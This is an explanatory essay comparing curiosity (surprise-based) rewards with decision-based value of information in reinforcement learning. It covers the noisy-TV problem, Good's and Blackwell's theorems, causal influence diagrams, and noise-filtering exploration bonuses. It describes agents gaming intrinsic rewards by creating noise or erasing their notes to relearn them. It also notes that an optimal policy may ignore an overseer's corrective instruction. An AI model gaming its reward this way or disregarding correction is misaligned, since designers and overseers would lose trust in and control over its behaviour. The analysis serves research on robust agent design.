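# Why agents that value information only for better decisions gain nothing from manufactured surprise, and which exploits remain

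## Two ways to make an agent want information

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to get a high payoff. There are two standard ways to make an agent seek information. A designer can give it extra reward whenever something happens that it failed to predict, or reward it only for how well its choices turn out, in which case it will look something up only when the answer might change what it does. The two agents may behave much alike in an orderly world, but not in front of a television showing random static. Nobody can predict static, so the first agent keeps collecting its reward and can watch forever. The second has no reason to watch, because nothing on the screen bears on its choices.

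Such static is noise, meaning randomness that affects no payoff and gives no information about any state of the world that does. An agent that earns reward from surprise can switch on the television itself, or erase its own notes and earn the reward for learning their contents a second time. Both are examples of manufactured surprise, which is unpredictability or ignorance that an agent creates to earn the reward for meeting or resolving it.

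### The basic terms

Someone is about to walk to the shops and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. This example, which Pettigrew (2024) also uses in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, illustrates most of the vocabulary.

A decision problem is a set of acts, a set of possible states of the world, and a payoff u(a, ω) for each act a in each state ω. Here the acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it, and the states are rain and dry. Suppose leaving it gives a payoff of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, while taking it gives 7 either way because it is a nuisance to carry.

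The agent's prior is its set of probabilities before it sees a signal, and its posterior is the set it has afterwards. Say the prior for rain is 50%, and the signal is a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(rain | forecast) = P(forecast | rain) × P(rain) / P(forecast)

A forecast of rain takes the agent from 50% to 80%, and a forecast of dry weather takes it down to 20%.

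The value of information is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing the signal, minus the expected payoff of choosing without it. With s for the signal and E for an expectation:

VOI = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[u(a, ω) | s] − maxₐ E[u(a, ω)]

Without the forecast, the agent should take the umbrella, which gives it 7, because leaving it at home gives an expected 5. With the forecast, the agent leaves the umbrella at home if the forecast is dry, for an expected 8, and takes it if the forecast is wet, for 7. This averages 7.5, so the forecast is worth 0.5.

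A poorer forecast can be worth nothing. If it is right only 60% of the time, a dry forecast still leaves a 40% chance of rain, which is high enough that the agent should carry the umbrella anyway. The forecast tells the agent something true about the weather, but its value is zero because the agent does the same thing whatever it hears. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) gives a similar example, in which an agent's best act switches when its belief passes 50%. News that moves the belief from 49% to 90% is worth a good deal to the agent, while news that moves it from 51% to 90% is worth nothing, though the two shifts are almost the same size.

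Information gain ignores acts altogether. It is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about some unknown, where entropy is average uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), and information gain = H(X) − H(X | S)

A fifty-fifty belief about rain has an entropy of 1 bit. The 80% forecast lowers it to about 0.72 bits, an information gain of 0.28 bits, and even the useless 60% forecast gives about 0.03.

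Belief movement is the size of the change from prior to posterior, added up over successive updates. For a yes-or-no question, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, add up the squared changes, with πₜ for the belief at time t:

m = Σₜ (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²

Their example is a woman following an election, whose probability that the Republicans will win starts at 35%, rises to 54% and then 78%, and falls back to 44%. Her movement is about 0.21, which is a lot, but she ends slightly less sure of the outcome than she started, so movement alone doesn't show that someone has learned.

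That leaves the prediction-error reward, which grows with how badly the agent predicted what it then observed. A common form is

r = −log₂ P(x)

where x is the observation and P(x) the probability the agent had given it. Think of someone who earns money for failing to foresee coin tosses. A fair coin pays one bit per toss, and no amount of practice will ever bring the income down.

Setting the coin beside the two forecasts shows how differently the four quantities treat them.

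| What the agent looks at | Expected surprise | Information gain about rain | Expected belief movement about rain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, right 80% of the time | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Forecast, right 60% of the time | 1 bit | 0.03 bits | 0.01 | 0 |
| Toss of a fair coin | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row in the surprise column has the same value. Before looking, the agent thinks a wet forecast and a dry forecast equally likely, so either one surprises it as much as heads or tails would. The coin scores zero under information gain because the weather was chosen as the unknown. If the unknown were how the next toss lands, the coin would score a full bit every time.

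### Why engineers pay for information anyway

Despite this flaw, designers reward agents for surprise because the task's own reward often gives an agent too little to learn from. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, usually one that an expert has written for the task. An agent that never comes across that reward cannot tell a good action from a bad one. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, note that even modern methods mostly fail when such rewards are rare in the environment.

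In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Agents with only that reward never found the goal, while agents that also received a prediction-error reward typically learned to reach it every time.

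The usual method is to give the agent a weighted sum of two rewards, r = α × r_int + β × r_ext, where r_ext is the task reward and r_int comes from the agent's own learning. When r_int rewards information, it is an information bonus. Its weight can be very small. In five Atari games with sparse rewards, Burda and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for the game score, and it improved results in four.

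Burda and colleagues also set the task reward to zero and ran agents on surprise alone in 54 environments. This worked surprisingly well. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a long run of hits leaves an increasingly complicated pattern of bricks, while losing restores the original wall, which the agent can already predict. So the agent learned to stay alive and scored points as a by-product. They suspect this worked partly because designers lay out games to reward players who look for new things. In some games, seeking surprise didn't lead to points, and the curious agent did worse than one pressing buttons at random.

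### The noisy television

Around 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning system whenever its model of the world mispredicts. He expected the system to get "bored" as its predictions improved, and to move on to parts of the world it did not yet understand. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, then pointed out that where the world is partly random, the predictions never improve, so the system never gets bored and fixates on whatever is inherently unpredictable, such as static. The paper proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of the errors.

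Prediction error became popular again anyway, and by 2018 the objection had become a stock thought experiment, the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues hadn't seen the effect in their games, so they went back to the nine-room maze, put a television in it, and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently if the run was long enough. A better model of the world would not have helped, because even a perfect predictor makes errors when transitions are random. The agent's expected reward is then the entropy of what happens next, so it heads for wherever that entropy is highest.

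This television is already a case of manufactured surprise, since the noise appears only because the agent keeps pressing the button. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found that the original prediction-error reward still fails completely in a world where some cells behave randomly, because the error on those cells stays high however long the agent trains.

### Where the theorem came from

The case for the other kind of agent, which wants information only for its decisions, rests on a theorem. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the theorem to an answer to a puzzle about probability. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse. It has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything you know about the race. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence, both figures are correct,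 yet anyone would rather base the bet on the second. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes found a question of this kind "highly perplexing".

Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published an answer in the journal *Mind* in 1931, based on what people use probabilities for. In her example, a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that will come out only in fine weather. The photographer weighs gains and losses by their probabilities and picks the act with the best expectation. Hosiasson then showed, for a series of bets, that someone who knows more about each case before betting expects to gain at least as much in total as someone who knows less. Torsell illustrates this with coins drawn from a bag, where red ones land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. A bettor who sees the colour first can choose a bet that suits the coin, and can still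 make the bet that looked best before seeing the colour.

Others found the same result. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in a two-page note in the 1920s but never published it; Brian Skyrms came across it in the Cambridge archives in 1986. L. J. Savage proved a form of it in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. I. J. Good published a three-page note on it in 1967, replying to A. J. Ayer, who had raised the racehorse puzzle ten years before. Philosophers usually name the result after Good. Pettigrew thinks the neglect of Hosiasson is a pity, because hers was the first version in print.

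In its standard form the theorem concerns an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and picks the act with the highest expected payoff. If evidence is free, such an agent never expects to do worse by looking at it before choosing, and it expects to do strictly better if there is some chance that the evidence will overturn the choice it would otherwise have made. (The proof is short, and rests on several premises.)

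The word "expects" matters here because true evidence can still mislead. Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, so without more information it is best to stay in. If it is actually windy and this person learns only that it is either sunny or windy, they go out and get 6 instead of 8. The theorem guarantees only that, by the agent's own probabilities before looking, the expected losses from such cases never exceed the expected gains from cases where looking helps.

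Two further results made the idea usable in practice. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked when one source of information is better than another for every decision. Building on work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he counted one experiment as more informative than a second if a decision-maker can achieve with the first every result achievable with the second. This holds exactly when the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that its signal can be produced by passing the first signal through a random process that does not depend on the state. For example, if a careless messenger randomly reverses the 80% forecast one time in three, it becomes the 60% forecast, and no agent has a reason to prefer the messenger's version in any decision problem. Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way because each is better for some decisions, so their values have to be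 calculated for a specific decision. The engineer Ronald Howard did that in 1966, treating the value of information as the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before acting. For the umbrella, with payoffs in pounds, that would be 50 pence.

### Three positions

One view is that this settles the problem of the noisy television. Static has no value of information, so an agent that wants information only for its decisions gains nothing by watching it or making more of it. The agent also wouldn't gain by forgetting things in order to relearn them, since by the theorem free evidence never leaves it worse off in expectation. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a theoretical treatment of bonus rewards, describes the noisy television in much the same way. It treats prediction error as a rough estimate of how much value of information an observation adds, and this estimate is badly wrong for static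 because the error stays high while the observations add no value.

A rival view holds that agents don't need to value information only for decisions to avoid this problem. On this view, the trouble in the maze came from rewarding error, and rewarding learning instead, with the noise filtered out, avoids it. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes a world of red boxes, each holding a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes full of white noise. An agent rewarded for progress soon learns to open the next red box and leave the blue ones shut. It needs no list of the decisions it will face later, which is a real advantage in something like the nine-room maze, where an agent that has never seen the goal can hardly work out what a fact is worth. But the pattern in a red box may be of no use to anyone, in which case the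 information-gain view still counts it as something learned, while the decision-value view counts opening the box as a waste of time.

The remaining position is that the theorem is correct but may not apply widely. Agents are immune to manufactured surprise only while the theorem's premises hold, and real agents often violate them. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms admires Good's proof and examines its assumptions, including that running the experiment does not change the thing being tested. His counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. He lights it beforehand to check that it works, which uses it up.

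## The case that decision value is immune

Costello's match is a good reason to go through the proof slowly. Each assumption enters at a particular step, and that step fails if the assumption does. A small decision problem illustrates the whole proof. Two states, G and B, are equally likely. Act A yields 10 in G and nothing in B, act C yields nothing in G and 10 in B, and Safe yields 9 in either state. Without more information, the agent picks Safe, since A and C each have an expected payoff of 5.

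An agent that learns the state gets 10 instead of 9, so learning the state is worth 1. A weaker signal may be worth nothing. After a signal that is right 80% of the time, the better of A and C has an expected payoff of 8, so the agent plays safe whatever the signal was. A signal that is right 95% of the time raises that payoff to 9.5, so it is worth 0.5. At 90%, acting on the signal does as well as playing safe, so only signals more accurate than that have any value.

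| What the agent sees | Expected surprise | Information gain about the state | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss of a fair coin | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Signal, right 80% of the time | 1 bit | 0.278 bits | 0 |
| Signal, right 95% of the time | 1 bit | 0.714 bits | 0.5 |
| The state itself | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |

### The proof

Let p stand for the agent's belief, meaning the probability p(ω) that it gives to each state ω. The expected payoff of any one act is a weighted average of its payoffs, with the beliefs as weights, so it is a straight line when plotted against p. In the example, with the probability of G along the bottom of the graph, the line for A climbs from 0 to 10, the line for C falls from 10 to 0, and the line for Safe is level at 9. The agent takes whichever act has the highest line at its current belief. Its best expected payoff is therefore

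V(p) = maxₐ Σ_ω p(ω) u(a, ω)

which in the example is the largest of 10p, 10(1 − p) and 9. The graph of V has a flat floor at 9 for beliefs between 10% and 90%, and it slopes up to 10 at either end.

The highest of several straight lines always makes a convex curve, which means that a straight line drawn between two points on the curve never passes below it. To see why, take a belief that is a mixture of two others, q and r. Whatever act is best at the mixture, its payoff there is the same mixture of what it would get at q and at r. But at q and at r the agent could choose afresh, and would do at least as well. In symbols, for any λ between 0 and 1,

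V(λq + (1 − λ)r) ≤ λV(q) + (1 − λ)V(r)

The other ingredient is that posteriors average out to the prior. Weight the posterior after each signal by the chance of getting that signal, and add them up:

Σₛ P(s) P(ω | s) = Σₛ P(ω, s) = P(ω)

The 95% signal moves the belief in G from 50% to either 95% or 5%, with equal chances, so the average is still 50%. An agent that expected the evidence to raise its belief in G would already have raised it.

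So a signal replaces a single belief with a spread of beliefs around the same average. On a convex curve, the average height of such a spread is at least the height at its centre (this is Jensen's inequality). Writing pₛ for the posterior after signal s,

VOI = Σₛ P(s) V(pₛ) − V(p) ≥ 0

The value is zero when the same act is best after every possible signal. The 80% signal is worthless because both of its posteriors are in the flat region, where Safe is best.

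Good's own proof is shorter. As Skyrms sets it out, the payoffs of an informed and an uninformed choice have the same formula, except that two operations are in a different order. The informed agent picks the best act for each signal and then adds up the payoffs over all signals, while the uninformed agent adds up first and then picks one act for all of them. The informed agent can't do worse, because it can choose separately for each signal.

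The longer route shows that the result assumes little about learning. Skyrms points out that the evidence might be a glimpse in bad light or an hour spent thinking a problem through, even if the agent couldn't write it down as a sentence. But the agent must trust the change in its beliefs in advance. For example, on the supposition that it will come to think rain 70% likely, it must now think rain 70% likely. Ulysses doesn't trust the change the Sirens would cause, because he expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe.

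### What follows for noise

Static on a screen is independent of every state that affects a payoff, so P(ω | s) = P(ω) whatever appears. Every posterior therefore equals the prior, and the value of watching is V(p) − V(p) = 0. This holds however unpredictable the static is and whatever the agent later has to decide. If watching or making the noise reduces the agent's payoff by c, the value is −c.

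Static has a decision value of exactly zero, so the agent is indifferent between watching it and looking away. It might leave a television on if it had nothing else to do and watching used no resources. In practice, watching takes time and electricity, and using even a little of either gives the agent a reason to stop.

### What follows for garbling

An agent can never gain by garbling its own evidence, and *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) gives a short argument for this. For any rule for acting on the garbled signal, an agent with the original signal can run the same random process, follow the same rule, and get the same expected payoff. In the example, a messenger who reverses the 95% signal one time in six turns it into the 80% signal, and its value drops from 0.5 to 0.

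Blackwell's theorem adds the converse. If every Bayesian decision-maker likes one signal at least as much as another, whatever their prior and whatever the decision, then the second signal is a garbling of the first. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this universal preference as equivalent to two other conditions, garbling and achievability.

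In 1951 Blackwell proved the hard direction only for problems with two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a proof of the equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an elegant proof of the hard part. If the second signal is not a garbling of the first, it allows some pattern of behaviour that the first does not, where a pattern lists how often the agent takes each act in each state. The patterns that the first signal allows form a convex set, so a flat surface can separate that set from the extra pattern. Using the surface's coefficients as payoffs gives a decision problem in which the second signal is strictly better.

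The number of bits a signal carries doesn't determine its value for a decision. A signal that reveals the state one time in ten and is otherwise blank carries only 0.1 bits, about a third of what the 80% signal carries. Yet in the example it is worth 0.1, while the 80% signal is worth nothing. Without the option of playing safe, the order reverses, and the 80% signal is worth 3 while the occasional revelation is worth 0.5. Neither signal is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the decision.

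Any summary of the evidence is a garbling of that evidence. In *Multi-agent decision making*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply this to groups of language models that vote or debate. The group's answer is a function of what its members privately know, so it can't be more informative than their pooled knowledge.

### What follows for forgetting and relearning

Forgetting is also a form of garbling. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* describes an agent that takes two readings from the same instrument and then forgets the second, which leaves it as well informed as if it had taken only one. So an agent can't expect to gain by erasing its notes, and relearning can at best bring it back to where it was.

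In the example, an agent that knows the state is G expects 10. If it wipes its memory, it will play safe and get 9. Learning the state again is then worth 1 to it, but only because it lost 1 by forgetting. If it relearns from the 95% signal instead, it expects 9.5, a net loss of 0.5. If it has to choose before it has relearned anything, it loses the full 1.

The value of information is a difference between two plans, and the agent never receives that difference as income. All it ever collects is the payoff of the act it finally takes. (If a designer paid out the difference as a bonus each time, the round trip would earn 1 per lap.)

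### The cap on the total

Every signal about the state is a garbling of the state itself, so no signal can be worth more than perfect information:

VPI = Σ_ω P(ω) maxₐ u(a, ω) − V(p)

In the example, the cap is 1, and it also applies to a whole series of looks. Each look is worth the expected rise in V, and these rises sum to the expected final V minus the initial V because the intermediate terms cancel. Suppose the agent takes repeated independent readings of the 80% signal before it chooses. One reading is worth 0, two together are worth 0.28, three 0.44 and four 0.57, and the total approaches 1 but never exceeds it. By contrast, an agent that earns one bit of reward for each coin toss can accumulate reward without limit.

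With these figures, two readings that agree leave the agent about 94% sure of the state, which is enough for it to abandon the safe option. Two signals that are each worthless alone are therefore valuable together, and an agent that considers only the value of the next reading would make the mistake of never taking the first. A second reading can also add nothing to a useful first one, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* shows with a 75% signal and an agent that must guess which of two equally likely states is true.

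The gain from information can be capped even without knowing the payoffs. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) measure information by the largest factor by which it could multiply the agent's expected payoff, over all possible non-negative payoffs. For a buyer who thinks a used car is equally likely to be sound or a lemon, a perfect inspection can at most double the expected payoff. In the running example, the expected payoff rises by a factor of only 10/9, because Safe already has a high payoff.

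### The six premises

The argument so far has used six assumptions.

- P1. The agent has a fixed utility over outcomes, and none over its own beliefs. Otherwise the payoff of an act need not be a straight line in p, and V need not be convex.
- P2. The acts and payoffs are given. The same acts and the same u stand on both sides of the subtraction that defines the value of information.
- P3. Making or seeing the signal changes no state and no payoff.
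- P4. Nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. In games with two players, as Berker and colleagues note, a better memory can leave a player worse off.
- P5. The agent maximises expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule and remembers what it has learned. Skyrms adds that it must be sure in advance that it will do so, since someone who expects to pick the worst act after looking has a reason not to look.
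- P6. Looking is free.

An agent that earns reward for surprise violates P1, because how surprising an observation is depends on what the agent believed. Any other information bonus violates P1 for the same reason. The theorem therefore does not apply to the agent in the maze with the television, even if that agent updates its beliefs perfectly.

P6 is the easiest premise to give up. Pettigrew subtracts the cost of the evidence from its value, which works even if the cost differs from one state to another. Gathering evidence also has an opportunity cost, because someone checking a weather app could have been making a sandwich. These costs can outweigh the value of useful evidence, but they can't make noise valuable, so dropping P6 doesn't let an agent gain from manufactured surprise.

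P2 allows the agent to be unsure which decision it will face. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds in that case, provided the agent updates on the decision once it knows which one has come up. The proviso matters because the decision can itself be evidence. In his example, an agent that looks at the evidence first but doesn't update on being offered a particular bet would take it, even though, on its own prior, the bet is certain to lose whenever it is offered. That agent would have done better not to look.

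### More than one decision

Most agents make many decisions, and something learned early may be useful only much later. The proof extends to this case if a whole plan counts as a single act. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every point, given everything it has seen and done so far. Each plan's expected total payoff is linear in the agent's starting belief, so the payoff of the best plan is convex, as before.

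An extra observation can only add to the plans available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore what it sees. Its best plan is therefore at least as good as before. Berker and colleagues draw the problem as a branching tree and group together the points that the agent can't tell apart. More information, or a better memory, splits some of these groups. Any strategy that worked before the split still works afterwards, since the agent can act the same way in each part.

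Noise remains worthless when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. A plan that depends on noise is a random mixture of plans that don't, and a mixture can't have a higher expected payoff than its best component. *Comparison of Sequential Experiments* (Greenshtein, 1996) extends the comparison of signals to experiments that run in stages.

Skyrms warns against applying the theorem repeatedly. Suppose the agent can always postpone its decision to make one more free observation. Each time, the theorem seems to imply that the agent should look before choosing, but an agent that always does so never chooses. This misapplies the theorem, which compares choosing now with looking and then choosing. Any chance of never deciding counts against the strategy as a whole, so P6 fails. If the agent could finish infinitely many observations and then act, its beliefs would converge and the theorem would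 apply to the whole series.

In a sequence of decisions, an agent can also lose value by destroying its own records. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes an agent that sees a coin toss, makes a first decision, and then forgets the toss. It gets a payoff of 1 if its second decision matches the toss. If it can see its first decision, it can use that decision as a note to itself and always get 1. If it can't, it has to guess, and its expected payoff is 0.5.

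### When an observation can matter at all

The structure of a problem is often enough to show that an observation is worthless, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) works this out with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs where arrows run from causes to effects and some of the nodes are decisions or payoffs. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent sees the variable before it decides.

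For a single decision D, an observation X can have positive value only if two things hold. There must be a chain of arrows from D to some payoff, because otherwise the agent's choice makes no difference. And X must still be connected to such a payoff once the agent takes account of D and everything else it sees. Formally, X is useless if

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

where U_D stands for the payoffs downstream of D, Pa_D for everything the agent observes before deciding, and ⊥ for d-separation. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. Fixing a variable in the middle of a path normally blocks it. The exception is a variable that two arrows on the path both point into. That one blocks the path until the agent learns it, or learns one of its effects, and then the path opens.

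If X passes this test for uselessness, the expected payoff of each act is the same for every value of X once the other observations are fixed, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring X. Everitt and colleagues also proved that whenever X fails the test, some choice of probabilities and payoffs for the graph makes X valuable. In the simplest case, X is a fair coin toss and the payoff is 1 if the decision matches it and 0 otherwise, so seeing X raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1.

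One example is a predictor that a university uses to estimate its applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant went to, and the school affects the grade. Gender affects neither, so knowing it has no value to the predictor. Knowing race has no value either if the predictor can see the school, but it becomes valuable if the university hides the school.

The television's static affects only what the agent sees, so it can affect a payoff only through the agent's decision. Fixing the decision blocks that path, so the static is worthless under any payoffs that leave the graph unchanged. Everitt and colleagues have a companion result about control, which covers making noise rather than watching it. The agent can gain by controlling a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to a payoff after all the useless observation arrows are removed. Once the arrow from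 the static to the decision is gone, nothing connects the static to any payoff, so the agent has no reason to press the button that produces it.

The exception in the definition of d-separation covers cases where a coin toss is noise by itself but informative alongside something else the agent can see. Suppose somebody encrypts the state in the running example, sending "same" or "different" according to whether the state matches a coin toss. The message and the toss are each worth nothing alone, but together they reveal the state and are worth 1. The agent still can't gain by encrypting its own evidence, since decrypting it only recovers the evidence it already had.

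A variable may be worth nothing even if the test doesn't show that it is useless. The test doesn't rule out the 80% signal, because the signal is connected to the payoff, but its value is zero with the payoffs given. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives, and that the analyst must already know the causal structure. The test also applies to information that a designer would like the agent to use. Carey, Lee and Evans observe that if a human overseer's corrective instruction has no bearing on the payoff, some optimal policy ignores it.

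When there are several decisions, one useless arrow can make another look useful. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) therefore removed useless arrows one at a time, repeating the test after each removal. The order of removal does not affect which arrows remain. They proved that observing a chance variable can have positive value exactly when its arrow survives. Their proof assumes the agent remembers enough to choose well at each point without knowing what rules it followed earlier. For more forgetful agents, Carey and colleagues proved that part of a proposed test is necessary, but left open whether the whole test is complete. Berker and colleagues found that computing the most that perfect information could be worth to an agent with perfect recall is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems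 whose solutions are easy to check. They also found that computing the most that a better memory could be worth to a forgetful agent is harder still, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

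## The case that filtered information gain is enough

An agent can't calculate the value of information without a decision problem, and it often has to explore before it has one. Suppose a household robot arrives a week before its owners decide what its chores will be. Without payoffs, it can't calculate what knowing the layout of the house is worth. It could average over every chore the owners might choose, but it would need a list of those chores, with a probability and a table of payoffs for each. Learning how the house works is much simpler and will help with almost any chore.

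Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue along these lines in *Information is Power* that a generalist agent should understand its surroundings before anyone gives it an objective. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that an agent that seeks only knowledge also avoids the familiar trade-off between exploring and collecting reward, because it only explores. Blackwell's theorem gives some support to learning before having an objective, since an agent that prefers a signal to a garbled version of it will be at least as well prepared for any decision that comes up.

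The remaining problem is noise in the reward. On the rival view, a designer can remove it without knowing anything about the task, and researchers have tried several methods.

### Separating what an agent can learn from what it can't

An agent may fail to predict an observation because it doesn't know the rule behind it, or because the rule itself is random. More data reduces the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but not the second, called aleatoric.

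Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolate the reducible part by subtraction. With θ for the unknown parameters of the rule and x for the next observation,

information gain about θ = H(x) − E[H(x | θ)]

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about x, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if it knew the rule. For a coin that the agent knows to be fair, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. Suppose instead that the coin is bent so that it lands on one side 80% of the time, and the agent has no idea which side. The next toss still has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the bend would lower that to 0.72 bits, so the expected gain is 0.28 bits. The expected gain from the toss after that is only 0.18 bits. However many times the agent tosses the coin, its expected gains can't add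 up to more than 1 bit, because that is all the uncertainty it had about the bend.

Caron and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the agent's prior puts enough probability near the true rule, then under mild conditions its beliefs settle on that rule, and the gain from one more observation shrinks to zero. The information bonus therefore fades and leaves only the task's own reward, whereas a bonus for prediction error isn't guaranteed to fade.

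The gain can fade slowly. For one standard family of models, it fades at the rate n^(−1/(2 + d/α)) after n observations, where d is the number of inputs to the rule and α measures how smooth the rule is. With α = 2, halving the gain at this rate takes 8 times as much data when the rule has two inputs and 64 times as much when it has eight.

Large neural networks can't do these Bayesian calculations exactly, so engineers often train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same data, and reward the agent where the networks' predictions disagree. Networks that have seen enough static all predict the same even spread of possibilities, so static stops earning a reward. Caron and colleagues illustrated this with a curve whose data were much noisier in the middle than elsewhere. The ensemble's total uncertainty peaked in the middle, but its estimated information gain stayed low there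 because the ensemble already had plenty of data from that region.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

The theory goes furthest for agents with no task reward at all. Aslanides and colleagues describe an agent that keeps a list of possible environments, gives each environment ν a weight w_ν, and predicts an observation e by averaging over the list:

ξ(e) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e)

An agent can assign an observation a low probability because it is unsure which environment it is in, or because the environments themselves are random. Early designs from 2011 did not separate these two causes. One of them used the prediction-error reward −log ξ(e), which works only in a deterministic world, where only the agent's ignorance can make an observation surprising.

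Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, rewarded the agent for information gain instead. In the version Aslanides and colleagues give, the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and its reward is the fall in the entropy of the weights it gives to the environments on its list. If static is equally likely in all of them, seeing it changes none of the weights and gives no reward. Orseau and colleagues proved that this agent does not count noise as information. It learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take, and it avoids traps it could never leave, where it would have little more to learn.

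In a demonstration on a small grid, one tile near a corner flashes random colours and gives no reward. Agents that seek improbable observations get stuck on it, while the agent that seeks information gain ignores it and explores normally.

However, these agents are models of ideal behaviour, and Aslanides and colleagues stress that they are not meant to be efficient algorithms. The ideal agent's list can include every random environment that a computer could simulate, but a practical filter has to estimate the noise with a network that is still learning.

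### Predicting the noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, offered a simple version. Their network predicts the next observation and also how far off that prediction is likely to be. The reward is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance:

r = ‖s′ − ŝ‖² − η × (total predicted variance)

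where s′ is the next observation, ŝ is the prediction and η sets how much to subtract. Once the network has learned that static is unpredictable, it predicts a large variance, which cancels the large error.

They tested it on a grid of connected rooms where one action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. An agent with a plain prediction-error reward explored little, while theirs explored well. An ensemble also worked, but random network distillation did not, although many researchers had thought it safe. That method rewards an agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed, randomly built network for the current observation, and the random numbers kept producing new observations.

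Subtracting variance stops rewarding noise only after a delay. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured this delay with pairs of handwritten digits. Each 0 was followed by the same 0, and each 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The variance method took about 400 training steps to stop rewarding both kinds of pair. Until then it rewarded the random pairs differently from the predictable ones, enough to draw an agent towards noise for a while. Their own reward treated the two kinds alike from the start and faded after about 150 steps.

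### Rewarding progress

Learning Progress Monitoring revives Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement in prediction. It uses two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large an error the previous version of the first network would have made. The reward is the predicted old error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. When the agent watches static, the old and new versions do equally badly, so the agent earns no reward on average.

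The second network avoids a problem with keeping the old version and comparing the two errors directly. Hou and colleagues proved that a comparison with a single earlier model can be negative even when the agent has learned something. Averaging over the possible earlier models removes this problem. Assuming a simple kind of noise, they also proved that the averaged reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is never less than a fixed multiple of the gain. This is only a lower bound, so a large reward doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned a lot.

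They then tried Learning Progress Monitoring in a three-room maze with 2,176 positions. In one version a wall showed flickering pixels, and in another the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Learning Progress Monitoring explored the most in both, reaching 1,434 and 1,340 positions. Without noise, a method that rewards observations far from anything in the agent's recent memory did best, reaching 1,276.

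A second test used a car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many bins each agent reached. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| What the agent earns reward for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
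| Disagreement in an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The bottom row is an older filter that ignores whatever the agent's actions don't affect. It works well until the agent gets a button that makes noise. Learning progress held up best, but it explored noticeably less than the ensemble when there was no noise to filter. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and its coverage varied by about 15 points between them.

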